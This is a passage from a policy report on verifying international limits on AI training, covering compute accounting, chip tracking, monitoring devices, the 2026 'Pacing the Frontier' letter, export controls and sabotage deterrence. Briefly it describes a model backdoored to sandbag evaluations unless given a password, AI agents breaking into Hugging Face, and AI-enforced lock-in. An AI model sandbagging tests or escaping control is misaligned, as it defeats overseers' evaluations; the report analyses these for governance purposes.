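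Random sampling can save a lot of work. Suppose the run has 10,000 intervals and the company has falsified 100 of them. If the verifier picks 300, it has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of missing every false one. Repeating those 300 intervals would take 432,000 chip-hours, or 18 days on 1,000 similar chips in the neutral data centre. A company that falsified only one interval would escape detection 97 per cent of the time, though it could hide much less that way.

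Chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and a clever cheat might hide something within them. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates this way of checking training as still needing research and development.

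### Checking before the model is usable

A check after training may come too late, since the company would already have the forbidden model. Harack and colleagues suggest encrypting the finished model with two keys, one from each side. The company could use the model only after it had passed the checks and the verifier had released its key. Another option is to lock the chips until the training plan has passed. The states could also test the model during training, but only with quick automatic tests, and sending large amounts of data to a neutral site would slow the training.

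Locks give a rival some power over a country's industry. A verifier could invent doubts about a model to delay its release, or stop issuing the licences that keep the chips running. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. But if the prover controls the lock, it can leave the agreement whenever it likes and keep all its hardware working.

This procedure wouldn't be enough to verify many other rules. Fine-tuning takes so little computing power that nobody could fully police it once copies of a model had spread. Rules on inference would require checks on an enormous number of conversations, many of them private, although a verifier could again take random samples. A model that uses the internet is even harder to check, because the neutral data centre can't recreate everything the model found there, and a cheat could use the connection to move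 data in or out.

### Accounting for the remaining chip-hours

The verifier also has to know what the data centre's other chips were doing. Suppose the site has 12,000 chips, which gives it 17.3 million chip-hours over the 60 days. The training run accounts for 14.4 million of them. If the company can show that it used another 2 million to serve customers, about 0.9 million remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden run of more than 20 million.

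Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The accounting has to cover all of a state's data centres together because, if developers can spread training over many sites, 23 data centres with the same unexplained remainder would have enough chip-hours between them for a forbidden run.

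### A second data centre

None of these checks would reveal a data centre the state had not declared. The company's training run could pass every check while a government laboratory trained a forbidden model elsewhere. A hidden site with 4,000 chips would need about seven months to use 20 million chip-hours. Three such sites working together would need about ten weeks. Each site would use roughly 4 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

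Harack and colleagues suggest that a verifying state could compare its rival's description of the rival's power grid with its own estimates, and look for places that use more power than the declared sites explain. But a map of the grid could also help an attacker choose targets. The comparison could be run in a neutral data centre, so that neither side saw the other's figures. Even then, the verifying state might phrase its questions so that the answers gradually revealed the grid, and the rival might work out how much the verifying state's satellites can see.

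Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than search for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and registered chips are easier to track than unmarked buildings are to find. Inspectors would count the chips at the start, or record them as they left the factory, and then use cameras to check that none left their declared data centres. Inspectors would need access but no new technology.

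The register would have to be very accurate, though, because the three hidden sites hold only 12,000 chips in total. That is 0.06 per cent of the frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted, and far fewer than the number without a known owner. Chips made after an agreement would be much easier to track than those already sold, so the uncertainty would shrink as old chips wore out or became obsolete.

Future chips could also report where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere it wasn't.

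### Equipment inside and outside the chip

The hardware that issues the commitments could be part of the AI chip or separate from it. The choice affects how soon states could use the hardware and whether a rival would trust it.

| | Inside the chip | Outside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for new equipment | At least a few years | Months for a simple device, perhaps up to two years for a complex one, plus installation |
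| Use with existing chips | Only if they already have the right features | Possible with some designs |
| Inspection by a rival | Impossible to complete without destroying the chip | Possible if the device is simple or both sides make it together |

Some chips already support confidential computing, which lets a chip run a program on data that even the chip's owner can't read, and prove to someone far away which program it ran. Nvidia has included it in its leading chips since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. But Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious weakness for a treaty, because a state might keep the chips in its own buildings for years and have its best engineers take some apart.

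Adding new chip features would probably require the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. To be sure that an American chip had no hidden functions, a Chinese inspector would have to examine Nvidia's design and TSMC's manufacturing process, which are among the most closely guarded secrets in the industry. An American inspector would have the same difficulty with a Huawei chip.

A separate device can be much simpler, because it doesn't have to do the AI calculations. The two states could make it in an older kind of chip factory, where the technology is less secret, or test samples until both were satisfied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that monitors every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The device makes a commitment to all the data passing through, and an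 auditor can later demand any of that data for checking in a secure facility.

The design by Cankaya and colleagues avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any computing, send a copy of the signal to the monitoring equipment. The two sides jointly produce any random numbers the system needs through a digital coin toss. The device also removes small timing changes and hidden header data that a cheat could use to smuggle out results. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Equipping the world's data centres would be a much bigger job, and nobody has a good estimate of its cost.

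A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which puts a secure processor next to each AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

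A cruder method is to limit how fast chips can communicate, which would reveal even less about the work because nobody would have to look at the code. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers contain very little. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could then serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. However, developers are working on training methods that need less communication, and if they succeed, the limit would stop fewer forbidden runs.

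If governments want an agreement within a few years, devices outside the chips look like the better choice. These devices can cover hardware already in use, and each side has a realistic chance of finding out what they do. Features inside the chips could eventually be more precise, but waiting for them means several more years of unverified computing.

### Six layers of checks

No single device would be enough against a determined state. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The sensors would help with compute accounting, because a data centre's power use gives some idea of how much work its chips have done. The other three are whistleblowers,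 interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

Several layers of checks are less likely to miss a violation than one. For example, if each of the six had a 50% chance of missing it, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But a state that planned to cheat would try to defeat them all at once. It could choose loyal engineers, coach them for interviews and have them work at a site with no taps or sensors. The layers would then tend to fail together, and the chance of missing a violation would be higher than 1 in 64.

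The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, since they require no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. A secret training run could be over in a few months and might need far fewer people.

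The technical layers are further from being ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. For example, nobody has yet shown how to use the data passing between chips to prove that the chips did only the declared work. Other unfinished tasks include building small computing centres that both sides can secure, and paying experts to try to defeat the equipment before a hostile state does.

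Scher and Thiergart also find that most of the methods they survey need years of research. They are more hopeful about an early agreement because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. With enough political will, states could send inspectors into each other's data centres now. They therefore disagree with more cautious writers less about engineering than about how much a government would let foreigners see. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that governments would often let them see too little.

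Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also favour a mixture of methods in their paper of 24 November 2026. They distinguish approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider them complementary. The training run described above would need all three, since it depends on inspectors, commitments and a neutral data centre. Shih and colleagues also want to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check, and to have the two countries develop the tools in a way both can trust. They say finding practical arrangements will take more testing and talks with governments and industry.

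Some Chinese experts sound more confident. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. This is mathematically true, and these methods, known as zero-knowledge proofs, would remove the need to send files to a neutral data centre. But they require so much extra computation that Harack and colleagues consider them impractical for large AI systems, at least for now.

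### What anyone has tried

The closest thing to a practical test is a small trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. The partners used secure hardware to evaluate an AI model, in work that OpenMined described in December 2024. This setup is meant to let the tester keep its questions secret and the developer keep its model secret. Harack and colleagues cite the trial as a practical example of using confidential computing for cooperative verification.

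The trial is encouraging for one step of the procedure, the private test, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest. The partners all wanted the trial to succeed, whereas a state hiding a violation would try to break the hardware or distort the test's results. Evaluating a model also doesn't show how its developer trained it or what else the developer used its chips for.

Nobody has shown that such a system could resist a great power. Harack and colleagues report that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. They also know of no public solution that would make a neutral data centre secure enough. Construction could start at once, but the builders might find that they can't protect its contents, in which case much of the verification scheme would fail.

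The tests themselves are another weak point. Secure hardware can prove that a test ran on the right model, but not that the test reveals what the model can do. A developer might train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks unless the user enters a password. The model would then pass the verifier's test and show its full abilities later, when someone entered the password. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages. Limits on the size of training runs avoid this problem, although a model within the limit may still be dangerous.

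Military computing is the hardest to check. An army may not want a rival to know where its AI chips are, let alone what they do. Harack and colleagues suggest putting a small data centre in a shipping container. Both states would inspect and seal the container, and the army would then move it to a secret location. The data centre would keep sending proof that nobody had tampered with it or broken the rules.

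Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative and explain how it could go wrong. A rival could locate the container by setting off electromagnetic pulses or small artificial earthquakes in a few different places and checking when the container's sensors registered each one. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. Repairs would also be awkward, because the army would have to bring a faulty container back for another inspection.

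A more modest version would allow only inference in the containers and keep all large-scale training in data centres at known locations. The army could keep using its AI systems in secret while the states watched for new ones. This would suit governments that worry mainly about a rival developing a much better model, but it would not limit how armies use the models they have.

### How much secrecy states could keep

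If the equipment worked as intended, it would considerably ease the transparency-security trade-off for commercial data centres. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state could detect more without requiring its rival to reveal as much. The verifier would learn where the data centre was, what hardware it held and whether the training run had passed, but not how the company had trained its model, which is the kind of secret Daley expects an inspector to pick up. Amodo calls this approach structured transparency. The parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep everything else private.

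Some need for trust would remain, but it would shift to the verifier's secret tests. The company has to believe that the tests don't copy its model, and the verifier has to believe that the company can't read them. Each side could examine most of the other's code before it ran, and use further automatic tests on the parts it wasn't allowed to see. The neutral data centre would also be an exceptionally attractive target for spies, because it would receive parts of the most valuable models from both countries. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might keep the right to erase its computers in an emergency. A state could also use that right to destroy evidence, so the others would probably have to treat an unexplained erasure as suspicious.

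The trade-off returns in full when a check fails. The cause might be a violation, a broken chip or a harmless difference in the rerun. Someone then has to find out which, and software may not be enough. Human experts could examine the files inside the neutral data centre and report only whether there was a violation. Such controlled access has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine sensitive source code in supervised rooms.

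But a person's memory can't be erased afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider banning the experts from working for governments or AI companies for several years. They say that in an extreme case the experts might have to live in isolation for years, but think this would seldom be workable. The automatic checks therefore protect secrets best when everything goes well, while an innocent state that needed to clear its name might have to reveal much more.

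Governments could begin with commercial training runs and exempt military computing, where secrecy matters most. That would make an agreement easier to accept, but the exemption would have to be small. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if perfect checks covered 80 per cent of a state's hardware. If the state had a million chips, the 200,000 unchecked chips could perform 20 million chip-hours of computing in about four days.

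## The 2026 call to build tools for slowing AI before deciding to slow it

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that governments could slow it later if they chose to. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI could advance faster than people can learn to understand or control it.

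### A request that doubters could sign

The letter is a few sentences long. Its signatories wrote that society might need to buy time, that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma, which rival governments also face, to the companies.

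The letter doesn't mention verification, name China or propose a treaty. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects comments from signatories who were more specific. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted the means for "credible, verifiable international coordination", but added that the world might never need to use them. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

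This modest request let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same text, but it disappointed some readers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the letter played down the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. He doubted that the "security measures" it mentions would help once self-improvement was properly under way.

The list had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories when akrolsmir (2026) copied it into *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day. The total soon reached 1,224. A little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. thezvi reproduces a comparison by Andrew Trask, who used staff numbers from LinkedIn and calculated that about one in 10 people at Anthropic had signed, compared with one in 30 at OpenAI and one in 50 at Google DeepMind.

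These shares are small, but the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, which was easy to do because it doesn't oblige a company to do anything.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to start slowing the improvement of their models, though not to stop training them. He had been convinced by AI's much faster progress since about the summer, which came from AI helping to build its successors, and by a swarm of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

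Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been pointless because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do at banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

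Embedded evaluators are a form of cooperative verification, with a company as the prover. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI followed. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Inspectors from a rival government would probably get less access than these evaluators, whom the companies invited.

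On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to set this period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A rival state could hardly check such a rule from outside, because a breach might involve only engineers using a model in their work before its waiting period ends.

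Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants better protection against the theft of American models.

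### Washington's answer

The administration responded more clearly to Amodei than to the July letter. Trump called the industry's fears "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. He told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission.

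Sacks had a point about incentives. A company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous compensation claims, which gives it a reason to be careful whatever its competitors do. But he did not address the problem the signatories had raised, that a company slowing down alone may fall behind less careful ones.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. On 29 September the White House issued an executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

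The US government had already held back particular products. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. But a company that can't sell a model can still use it to build the next one, which is what worried the signatories.

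The new dialogue with China and the incident channel are the closest the government has come to the international effort the signatories requested, but neither is a programme to develop verification tools.

### What an early start is worth

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends research on verification, along with diplomacy that creates "option value". They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but their preferred way of slowing it would be impossible without preparation. They argue that verification tools would give governments something similar to a financial option, which is the right to buy something later without any obligation to do so. Governments could use the tools for an agreement, but wouldn't have to.

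The value of starting now is roughly:

q × r × V − c − h

Here q is the chance that governments come to want a deal, and r is the chance that, if they do, early work determines whether they get one. V is the value of the deal, c is the cost of the work, and h is the work's expected harm.

Suppose a deal would be worth $1,000 billion, there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will want one, and there is a 10 per cent chance that early work will then be decisive. The expected benefit is $10 billion. If the work costs $2 billion and its expected harm is $3 billion, starting now is worth $5 billion. Changing one number at a time gives:

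| Change | Value of starting now, $ billion |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Cost doubles to $4 billion | 3 |
| Chance that governments want a deal falls to 5% | 0 |
| Chance that early work is decisive falls to 2% | −3 |
| Value of the deal falls to $200 billion | −3 |
| Expected harm rises to $15 billion | −7 |

The cost of early work rarely decides whether it is worth doing. If a deal would be worth $1 trillion, the work pays for itself when there is more than a 1 in 200 chance that governments will want a deal and that the work will prove decisive, both together. Someone who accepts that value and still opposes the work must believe that governments are very unlikely to want a deal, that early work is very unlikely to matter, or that the tools are dangerous.

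Most of the argument for starting now rather than in five years depends on r. If governments could send inspectors into each other's data centres once they decided to, early research would add little and r would be small. It would be larger if they needed equipment that takes years to design and install. The test ban negotiators of the 1990s benefited from a monitoring network that scientists had begun designing some twenty years earlier, which suggests that r can be substantial.

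h matters more to people who fear the tools themselves. A 1 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster whose harm equalled the deal's full value would add $10 billion to the expected harm and cancel the entire benefit.

The numbers are also not independent. A working method of verification could raise q, since some governments may show no interest in a deal only because they think nobody could check it. Vance's doubt about whether China would join a pause could be read this way. But verification could not make a deal attractive to a government that wants to win.

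### Smaller projects in more buildings

Falling compute needs may make the option less valuable with time. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and that a violator wants to finish in 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the violator needs:

10^27 / (90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 320,000 chips

At about one kilowatt per chip, such a project would draw some 320 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. After three years, the same project would need:

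| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320,000 | 320 MW |
| 1.8 times | 55,000 | 55 MW |
| 3 times | 12,000 | 12 MW |
| 6 times | 1,500 | 1.5 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centres above about 10 megawatts. With a threefold yearly gain, the violator could get below that level by using two buildings, and with a sixfold gain, one small building would be enough.

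Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Their uncertainty range is about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so the sixfold case is slightly above it. If AI is now speeding up AI research, as Amodei believes, these older figures may be too low.

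The calculation probably overstates the danger. A violator with 12,000 chips would get a model of a kind that had been dangerous three years earlier, and by then other countries might have better defences against it. But a model that could design a biological weapon would still be dangerous. An agreement that limited computing might also slow the gains in efficiency, because new methods need testing, often on many chips.

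Distributed training makes the search even harder. If developers learn to train efficiently over slow connections, a violator could split those 12,000 chips among twelve ordinary buildings, each using about a megawatt.

The number of chips already installed also matters, because inspectors would have to trace unregistered chips by other means. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If, for illustration, that stock doubled every year, it would reach about 160 million in three years. Inspectors would have to trace only today's 20 million if manufacturers began registering every new chip now, but up to 160 million if registration began three years later. Losing track of 1 per cent would mean 200,000 missing chips in the first case and 1.6 million in the second. Even 200,000 is more than enough for a project that needs 12,000, so a register started now would still leave a considerable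 risk, though the risk would shrink each year as some of today's chips wore out.

Armed forces could also limit the option to slow AI by training models in the buildings where they plan military operations, which would make inspections much harder to accept. Governments could put large training clusters in separate buildings at little cost if they did so at the design stage. Moving the clusters later would be expensive and would probably interrupt military work.

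### Tracking chips before there is a treaty

To stop chip smuggling, the US Congress may soon require some of the equipment that an international AI agreement would need. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring. Manufacturers would also have to report credible evidence that chips had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

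On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include this bill and two others in the final version of the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, based this on unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. The main American measures then stood as follows:

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
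|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Match Act | Presses allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
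| Commerce Department rule | Requires licences for some overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the Commerce rule can also apply to chips already in a data centre if the operator starts using them for a large Chinese customer. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing who uses the chips as well as where they are.

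Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law. A late reversal is still possible, as in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports, despite Sacks's opposition. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the administration was giving lawmakers technical advice on the measures but had not endorsed them.

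Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible. Nvidia then announced on 30 November that customers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can report where the chips are. The company may have made real technical progress, or it may have changed its position because Congress was about to require tracking. Either way, an industry's claim that a check can't be done deserves some suspicion when the check would reduce the industry's sales.

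Location tracking would give engineers useful practice and create records of newly exported chips, but it would fall far short of verifying a treaty. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, while China would need to count the chips in places like Texas and Virginia to check an American promise. Only American officials would receive the location data, and the tracking would also exclude Huawei's chips.

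The export controls also work against tracking to some extent. If fewer American chips go to China, tracking them will reveal less about Chinese computing, and Chinese companies will have more reason to buy from manufacturers that send no data to Washington. The controls may still be worthwhile to preserve an American lead. But they give Beijing grounds to suspect that verification is another way to hold China back, which is how Global Times saw Amodei's essay.

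Congress could make the system more useful for an agreement by applying the same requirements to chips in the United States. American officials could then offer China access to the American records in return for equal access to Chinese ones. The current bills include no such exchange, and lawmakers who support tracking because they distrust China would be hard to persuade.

### A limit reached in steps

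The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI gives an idea of how much the tools might eventually have to do. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth the size of the run in the example above, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would also require states to track any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so smaller groups could do little harm on their own.

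The draft would also restrict some AI research, including work that makes training more efficient. Otherwise, efficiency gains would weaken the limit every year. But research is far harder to monitor than chips, and many scientists who would accept a limit on large training runs would object to this restriction.

States could accept all this in stages. They could begin by declaring their large data centres and counting the chips in them. Next they could admit inspectors and install monitoring equipment while letting companies train whatever they liked. Once the equipment worked, they could cap the size of training runs, setting the limit high enough at first to stop only the largest and lowering it later if both sides agreed.

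This order makes the early commitments easier to keep. A state that lies about its chips in the first year gains little, because nobody has yet relied on its word and stopped training models. If the other side discovers the lie, the liar loses the chance of the later agreement. Each side also learns how the other responds when an inspector finds something odd, before much depends on that response.

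This method helps least at the last step, because a government that cheats then has no later stage to lose. Cheating also brings the largest advantage at that step, since the other side has given up the most. Governments may never reach it. They could complete the chip count, announce a success and leave the cap to their successors. The count would still be of some use to a later government that wanted a cap, provided someone kept the records up to date.

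MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. Counting chips could begin without that will because a count wouldn't limit anything, but both governments would still have to want the count.

### Reasons to hold back

One reason to wait is that later tools will be better. Engineers might spend years designing a monitoring device for today's chips, only for developers to change how they build data centres. In the example above, suppose that waiting two years would halve the cost of the work, from $2 billion to $1 billion. With everything else unchanged, waiting would be better only if the chance that the work proves decisive stayed above 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for starting now.

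The case for waiting is stronger for installing devices than for researching them. Nobody should fit an unproven device to millions of chips, but engineers won't find out which devices work by waiting. Governments can pay for prototypes and invite experts to break them, and decide later whether to go ahead with the expensive installation.

Others worry that a rival might see the United States studying how to slow AI, take it as a sign of weakness, and hold out for a better deal. This is possible, but it would be an odd conclusion about a country that is still developing AI rapidly. The United States funded test-ban research for decades while it kept testing nuclear weapons underground, and the research didn't oblige it to stop.

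Giving away a lead is a more serious concern, but it applies mainly to slowing down, not to building the tools. Anthropic itself wants tighter controls on chips so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028, which it thinks would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead, to gain more influence in negotiations and more time to manage risks. mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States, as the only country now able to produce a frontier model, could slow down without China.

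If the lead is that large, the United States could probably slow down somewhat without a treaty, and would only need to check that China was not catching up. But a comfortable lead also makes it tempting to put off negotiations, as Nixon did with multiple-warhead missiles, and China has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it permanently behind. The best time for a deal may therefore be when the leader is no longer sure of staying ahead, and a government could not build the tools quickly at that point.

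The tools could also do harm even without a treaty. A system that tracks the location of every exported chip could help the US government put pressure on the countries that bought them, especially if a later version could switch the chips off. At home, a government that monitors computing to find dangerous training runs could start watching what its critics use AI for. Because of this kind of risk, Fist and colleagues oppose any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

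Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting what the tools can do. A device that confirms a chip's location doesn't need to read the chip owner's files, and a device that can't turn chips off can't be used to shut down a hospital. Legislators can forbid other uses of the data and let courts examine complaints. These protections are easier to write before an agency gets used to having the data. They will be weakest in countries where courts can't restrain the government, including one of the two most important parties to any agreement.

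### Agreements that nobody can undo

The most serious objection is that an agreement enforced by AI could become permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI could let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI system could store exact copies of its goals and correct any errors in them. It could also delegate enforcement to other AI systems that shared those goals and did not age. If the world's main powers made such an institution strong enough to defend itself, it might be impossible to overthrow.

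A treaty that starts as a temporary limit on AI could gradually hand its enforcement to AI systems. Governments might first let these systems search the monitoring data because there is too much for people to read. They might then let them decide what counts as a violation, because human committees are slow, and finally let them shut down a violator's chips. Each change would make the agreement harder to cheat, but together they could leave future governments unable to correct a bad rule, such as one that protects the power of whoever signed the treaty.

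Cameras, seals and chip registers fall far short of a permanent institution. They need people to maintain them and governments to pay for them, and a state can expel the inspectors. An agreement that limited the most advanced AI would also delay the technology that could make a permanent institution possible. The argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman applies just as well without an agreement, because the winner of a race could use AI to make its own rule permanent. Anyone who counts this danger against verification should also count it against having no verification.

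The drafters of an agreement could keep people in charge of judging violations and have it lapse unless the parties renewed it every few years. These provisions would make the agreement less secure. A state would know when the limits might end and could prepare by stockpiling chips and planning a training run to start the next day. Making it easier for a government to leave an agreement it regrets also shortens the breakout time of a government that never meant to comply.

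## Deterrence by sabotage as the alternative to a verified agreement

States that cannot check each other's promises can still deter each other by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if one great power tried to dominate the rest by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that a government that expected this would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

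Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the three published their proposal.

### A threat instead of a treaty

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs neither trust nor a treaty. A rival that builds superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Other states therefore have a motive to stop the project even if they think the rival means well.

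*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), argues that states also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI projects. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. Fixing all this would take time and money that a developer needs to stay ahead. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it, so a government could start using this form of deterrence without negotiating anything.

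Hendrycks and his co-authors think deterrence by sabotage will arise by default and want to make it safer. They recommend that states discuss which steps would provoke sabotage and agree on a series of escalating responses, starting with mild ones. Inspections could come later. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage could be one.

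Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is less sure that the threat would work. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he assumes the United States is in the lead and splits the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one person's guesses, but they show how quickly the odds fall when a threat depends on several judgements by two governments.

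### Seeing the red line

A government that threatens sabotage has to know when to carry it out. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people, which he calls an intelligence recursion.

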